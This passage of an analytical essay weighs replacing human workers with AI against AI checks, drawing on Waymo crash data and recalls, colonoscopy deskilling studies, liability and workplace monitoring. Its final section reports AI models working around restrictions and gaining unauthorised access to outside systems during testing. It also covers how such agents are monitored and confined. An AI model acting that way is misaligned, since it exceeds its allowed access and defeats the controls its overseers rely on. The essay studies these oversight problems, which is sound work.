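*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and compares the company's crashes with police-reported ones involving human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road. Waymo had 79% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The largest difference was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes.

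Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The rates are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as the mileage has grown. It was already 80% after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), so the early results were not due to luck.

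All of these are Waymo's own calculations, although it publishes the data behind them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison done for IIHS. Until June 2025, driverless companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only the incidents that met this test, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 68% fewer per mile than people. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

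The two sets of figures agree on the size of the reduction but not on how often people crash. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while that of Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues did neither, and they covered a wider urban area. Even if a sceptic compared the higher of the two injury rates for Waymo's cars (0.67) with the lower of the two for people (1.49 across all cities), Waymo's rate would be 55% lower. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because the definitions don't match.

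### Driverless cars against cars with a check

The break-even condition requires a comparison with human drivers who have a good machine check, not with average drivers. The closest available comparison comes from insurance data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers in general and 86% less frequent than for people driving the newest cars, which often have features such as emergency braking. Bodily-injury claims were 92% and 90% less frequent, respectively.

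These percentages also show how much better the newest cars did than the average. Waymo's rate of property-damage claims is 12% of the general rate and 14% of the rate for new cars, so new cars had about 14% fewer of these claims than average (12 ÷ 14 = 0.86). By the same calculation, they had about 20% fewer injury claims. Rounding makes both figures imprecise, and people who buy new cars may drive differently. But the reduction in property-damage claims is close to the one crash in eight that emergency braking should prevent.

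Crashes into the car ahead allow a more direct comparison, because emergency braking is designed to prevent them and prevents about half. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. That result is based on only two crashes, but even the low end of the confidence interval is a 63% reduction. Some of the human-driven cars would have had emergency braking, which makes the result more impressive.

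Waymo therefore passes the break-even test by a wide margin on the city streets where it has been tested. To match even the 68% reduction that IIHS found, a machine check would have to prevent about two thirds of all human crashes. Existing checks prevent far fewer, partly because they are so limited. A check that also stopped drivers from speeding, running red lights or starting the car while drunk might close much of the gap, though many drivers would resent it.

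### What the crash rates leave out

The benchmark for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is fair for estimating what would happen if driverless cars replaced the present mix of drivers. But the benchmark doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver in a modern car, who may be the real alternative for its passengers. Waymo says no public data are good enough to make that comparison.

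Waymo's figures also look better because some of its cars have nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 driverless cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 were empty. This can't explain most of the reduction, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much as injury crashes.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles, so having none proves very little. Over 271 million miles, it would have had about six. Waymo counts only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so by its own count it has had at most about three fatal ones. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three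 or fewer about 15% of the time.

Waymo's cars can also get information from a remote human agent when they encounter something they can't interpret. This resembles the screening programmes that send radiologists only the uncertain cases. The crash rates therefore reflect the cars and their helpers together, and don't show how the cars would perform if the helpers were unavailable, for example during a city-wide power cut that left hundreds of cars needing help at once.

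The results may not apply to other companies either, because Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Its former rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, but nobody outside the company knows how many miles its cars drove. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Using data only from the company that survived and chose to publish is likely to make the technology as a whole look safer than it is.

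### One fault in every car

Waymo's record also includes common-mode failures, which a low crash rate can hide. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the road. Waymo said it had installed a software fix in every car by mid-November, but US regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the recorded violations happened after the fix.

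Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and nobody has compared the rates. The episode still weakens the argument that a company can correct a fault in every machine at once. A central update can also leave the fault in every machine, and in this case the inquiry into whether the update had worked came about a year later.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble on freeways. The company had already issued a recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The problem returned, and on 17 November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) mentions construction zones on Highway 101. By the next day, Waymo had suspended freeway rides everywhere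 (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

None of this contradicts the crash rates, because they exclude freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a useful comparison. Waymo had expanded onto roads where it could not yet show that it met the break-even condition. Its record on city streets was a good reason to try freeways, but that record could not show how the cars would respond to a closed lane at 65 miles an hour.

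## Effects on skill, responsibility and human control

When California ordered Waymo off its freeways, the company suspended freeway rides within a day, and its passengers could take slower roads or find a human driver. A hospital that had replaced its staff would find it much harder to stop a faulty machine, even if the machine usually made fewer errors than the staff had. So besides comparing error rates, an employer has to ask which arrangement leaves people better able to oversee the work. To oversee it, people must be able to notice a fault, understand it, stop the system, and carry on without it.

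### Noticing, understanding, stopping and carrying on

When a machine checks human work, a person still handles every case and can notice problems the machine misses. A nurse can see that a patient has reacted badly to a dose even if the scanner reported a match. Under replacement, people learn of faults from audits, complaints and accidents. For example, some of the evidence that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses came from Austin's school district. But some faults show up too rarely in any one worker's cases for that worker to notice. If an update made a machine renew one drug slightly too often, people could find the change in a complete log within days, whereas a thousand physicians who drifted the same way might never notice. Workers can also fail to notice that a check has broken.

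People who do the work themselves are more likely to understand a fault than people who mostly watch. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how people who mostly watch can misread one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which the automatic system had correctly started. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. The operators had the authority to override the machine, but they made the accident worse because they didn't understand the fault.

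Replacement makes it easier to stop the system, because one order can halt every copy of a machine. But managers will hesitate to switch off the machines if that also closes the service, so the ability to stop them depends on whether people can take over the work. An organisation that switches off an automated check loses only the protection it gave, because the workers are still there. After replacement, the organisation needs enough people on hand who are still good at work they no longer do every day.

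### Whether AI erodes skill

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while a physician examines the bowel. This is a machine check because the physician still does the work, although the software runs during the examination rather than after it.

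Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI during about three months before the introduction and about three months after it. Physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

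The 19 physicians had almost 28 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and focused without it. If so, regular practice without the tool may not prevent the problem, because these physicians did nearly half of their examinations without it.

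The fall may also have other causes. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against attributing it to AI alone. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier physicians may have searched less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each physician spent looking.

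Physicians found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations where they used AI. That is 2.9 percentage points higher than in examinations without AI during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived, though the second difference could be due to chance. The physicians may have become so much less careful that the tool did not make up for it, or something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection both with and without it. If the physicians had become less careful, randomised trials of such tools may exaggerate the benefit, because they would compare AI with physicians who perform worse than they did before they had it.

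The fall was also much larger among the five female physicians, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male physicians went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. A group that starts with an unusually high rate often falls back later by chance. That could explain why some physicians' rates fell more than others, but it could explain the average fall only if the overall starting rate was also unusually high. Advanced adenomas are more likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination did not change. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI and treats this study as an early signal.

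A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the physician found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced physicians, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Allowing for chance, their rate afterwards could have been as much as about 5 percentage points lower than before AI. Their rate also didn't improve while they used AI, so they may never have relied on it.

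The seven less experienced physicians' overall rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they lost it. Most of the gain from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the physicians. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which raised the group's overall rate. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could also have hidden some loss of skill.

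Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish physicians were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and they suggest that the effect may wear off. If so, the Norwegian result would be reassuring about a hospital that gives up a tool permanently. The Polish study is the better guide to a sudden failure, because the staff would have expected the tool's help the day before.

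Other evidence suggests that people can learn from an automated check. Clinicians at Penda triggered fewer red alerts as they gained experience with their AI check. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed physicians at one centre for three years after it introduced AI for colonoscopy. Their detection rates without AI did not decline, and physicians who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. Those with low detection rates neither improved significantly nor got worse. The researchers included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues also note that physicians may simply have learned with time.

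The timing of the help may affect how much skill people keep. A clinician who writes a plan and then receives an objection has practised making the decision and learns where it went wrong. A physician whose screen marks each polyp as it appears may get less practice at searching. None of these studies compared the two designs, but the possible loss of practice is a good reason for a check to wait until the person has finished. Replacement gives people neither practice nor feedback, so it should damage skill more than either design.

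Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a conference discussion in which Eric Poon of Duke Health said that when AI is missing, "everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. The surgeon Nabil Chehade replied that he had once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. His example supports letting a skill go once people can handle the new technology's failures without it, but until then someone on site still needs to know the old method.

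### Who takes the blame

Responsibility also affects oversight, because people who fear blame may hide faults or defer to the machine. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here the person shields the technology rather than the driver.

Early headlines about Three Mile Island blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, although it also criticised the plant's management and recommended better control rooms. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but objects that focusing on them obscures the role of the people who designed the control room, put off repairs and failed to enforce standards. The nurse convicted in the Vanderbilt case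 was in a similar position, although she had more control over what happened than the operators did.

Human review probably creates the most dangerous crumple zone, because the reviewer formally approves work done by someone else's machine, often with little time to examine it. When a machine checks human work, the worker at least made the decision being judged. With replacement, there is no worker nearby to blame, so attention should turn to the employer and the developer. That could give them a stronger reason to prevent errors, unless contracts shift the cost elsewhere. A legal expert interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) says that many contracts for medical AI require a physician to sign off and broadly disclaim the vendor's liability.

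People seem to judge a clinician more harshly if the clinician ignored an AI alert. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. The experiment's lead author warns that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it when no AI was used.

A later experiment suggests that a machine check protects the clinician from blame better than human review of the AI's output does. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.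 Nearly 75% of jurors found that the first radiologist had failed in their duty of care, against 53%, still a majority, for the second. The gap is large, but the jurors read short written cases without lawyers or jury discussion, so the percentages are weak evidence about real trials.

Fear of blame can also change which alerts people act on. Suppose a physician expects to suffer 10 times as much for rejecting a correct alert as for acting on a false one. It is then in the physician's interest to act on any alert with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If one alert in six is right, that means acting on all of them, and five out of six of the resulting tests or treatments will be unnecessary. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes the same point about radiologists, saying they have an incentive not to disagree with AI. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra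 tests, and everyone pays for them.

This is the reverse of alert fatigue, and a hospital could have both problems if staff dismiss routine warnings but obey those that could be cited in a lawsuit. In earlier work by the same team, mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. A hospital that measures the precision of its alerts could therefore help a clinician show that rejecting one was reasonable.

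In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, published a legal statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* explains that under the statement, professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to check its output, but also if they fail to use AI when a competent colleague would have. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes one example, a radiologist who does not use an extremely effective AI system. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on other technologies.

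By the same reasoning, a court would probably ask whether a competent colleague would have investigated an alert, not just whether the clinician obeyed it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that a clinician's poor understanding of a tool would support a claim of negligence, and advises healthcare providers to train staff before introducing one. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm from uses they could not foresee, so if a hospital builds a check on such a model, most of the legal risk may stay with the hospital and its staff.

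American courts have given little guidance. An executive at The Doctors Company, an insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had centred on AI. She expected clinicians to face criticism both for not using AI and for relying on it too heavily. The expert interviewed in 2026 advises physicians to record their use of AI in the patient's notes. Giving a specific reason for rejecting an alert would help more than picking the default option from a menu, as many physicians do today.

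### Records, rankings and obedience

The records that could protect a worker also give managers power over that worker. A log of alerts shows who triggered them, who ignored them and how quickly each person worked. Penda ranked clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved, and an American burn unit displayed each nurse's scanning rate. Employers can argue that this feedback makes patients safer, and both workplaces improved on the measures they tracked.

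Unions worry that employers will also use the data for other purposes. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, argues that nurses must be free to override an algorithm, and it objects to employers using technology to monitor and deskill them. Ford agreed not to discipline workers based on such data alone. A hospital could go further and promise not to discipline anyone for errors that a check catches. That would keep the data useful for safety and give staff one less reason to work around the check.

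The EU's AI Act treats software that monitors or evaluates workers as high-risk. From December 2027, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using it. A medication check bought purely for patient safety might fall outside this category until a manager starts using its log to assess nurses. EU data protection law also generally forbids letting software alone make decisions with serious consequences for a person, such as dismissal.

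Ranking workers by how often they follow AI advice can make the advice effectively mandatory. In the later trial at Penda, reviewing physicians did not endorse the advice in 8% of red alerts, but a clinician who wanted a perfect score would have had to follow that advice too. If an AI checks every decision and workers must accept every objection, it has in effect replaced their judgment, and they are left only to carry out the decisions and take the blame.

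A mandatory check is much less of a threat when it covers a small part of the work. A barcode scanner that blocked every mismatch would still leave the nurse to judge whether the patient looked ill, whether the order made sense and whether to call the physician. An AI that reviews diagnosis, tests and treatment would leave staff much less to judge. Formal permission to override the AI doesn't prove that staff are free to do so, because they may fear the consequences. A better test would be to give them simulated cases with some wrong alerts and count how many of those alerts they reject. If they reject almost none, the employer should judge the arrangement by the standards for full replacement, including the AI's own error rate.

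### When the worker is a machine

Full replacement would stop nurses from taping barcodes to carts to get around checks, but AI systems can also work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models did this during tests and internal use, including some that involved the websites of American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but an agent that controls prescriptions or payments could do more harm. If one copy of a model finds a workaround, every other copy that meets the same obstacle may also use it.

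Supporters of replacement can reply that machine work is much easier to inspect than human work. Koppel and colleagues had to follow nurses around wards to find out why they bypassed the scanner, and could not tell from the log whether a scanned wristband was real or copied. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that after some models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic could review more than 141,000 recorded test runs, while no hospital has a comparable record of its nurses' shifts.

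However, at five minutes per run, a person would need 11,750 hours, or more than six working years, to read such a record of 141,000 runs. Software would have to do most of the reading, so human oversight of the agents would depend on that software's detection rate. The record also reveals faults only after they occur.

Developers can also test a machine more thoroughly than an employer can test a person. They can put it in the same situation 100,000 times, while nobody could watch a nurse through 100,000 medicine rounds. If the machine never breaks a restriction in those tests, developers can be 95% confident that it would do so less than about once in 33,000 similar attempts. But the result applies only if real work resembles the test. In the incidents that Axios describes, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet,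 so even the people running the tests were wrong about the conditions.

Factories prevent some human mistakes through the design of their equipment, such as a peg in a press that keeps the wrong panel from lying flat. Employers can limit an AI agent in a similar way by giving it no access to certain records. This is safer than telling it not to open them, because it might not follow the instruction. An agent that only renews prescriptions doesn't need permission to change a dose, and a separate system can refuse any request to do so. The employer should still test that barrier, because an agent may find a gap that the designers missed.
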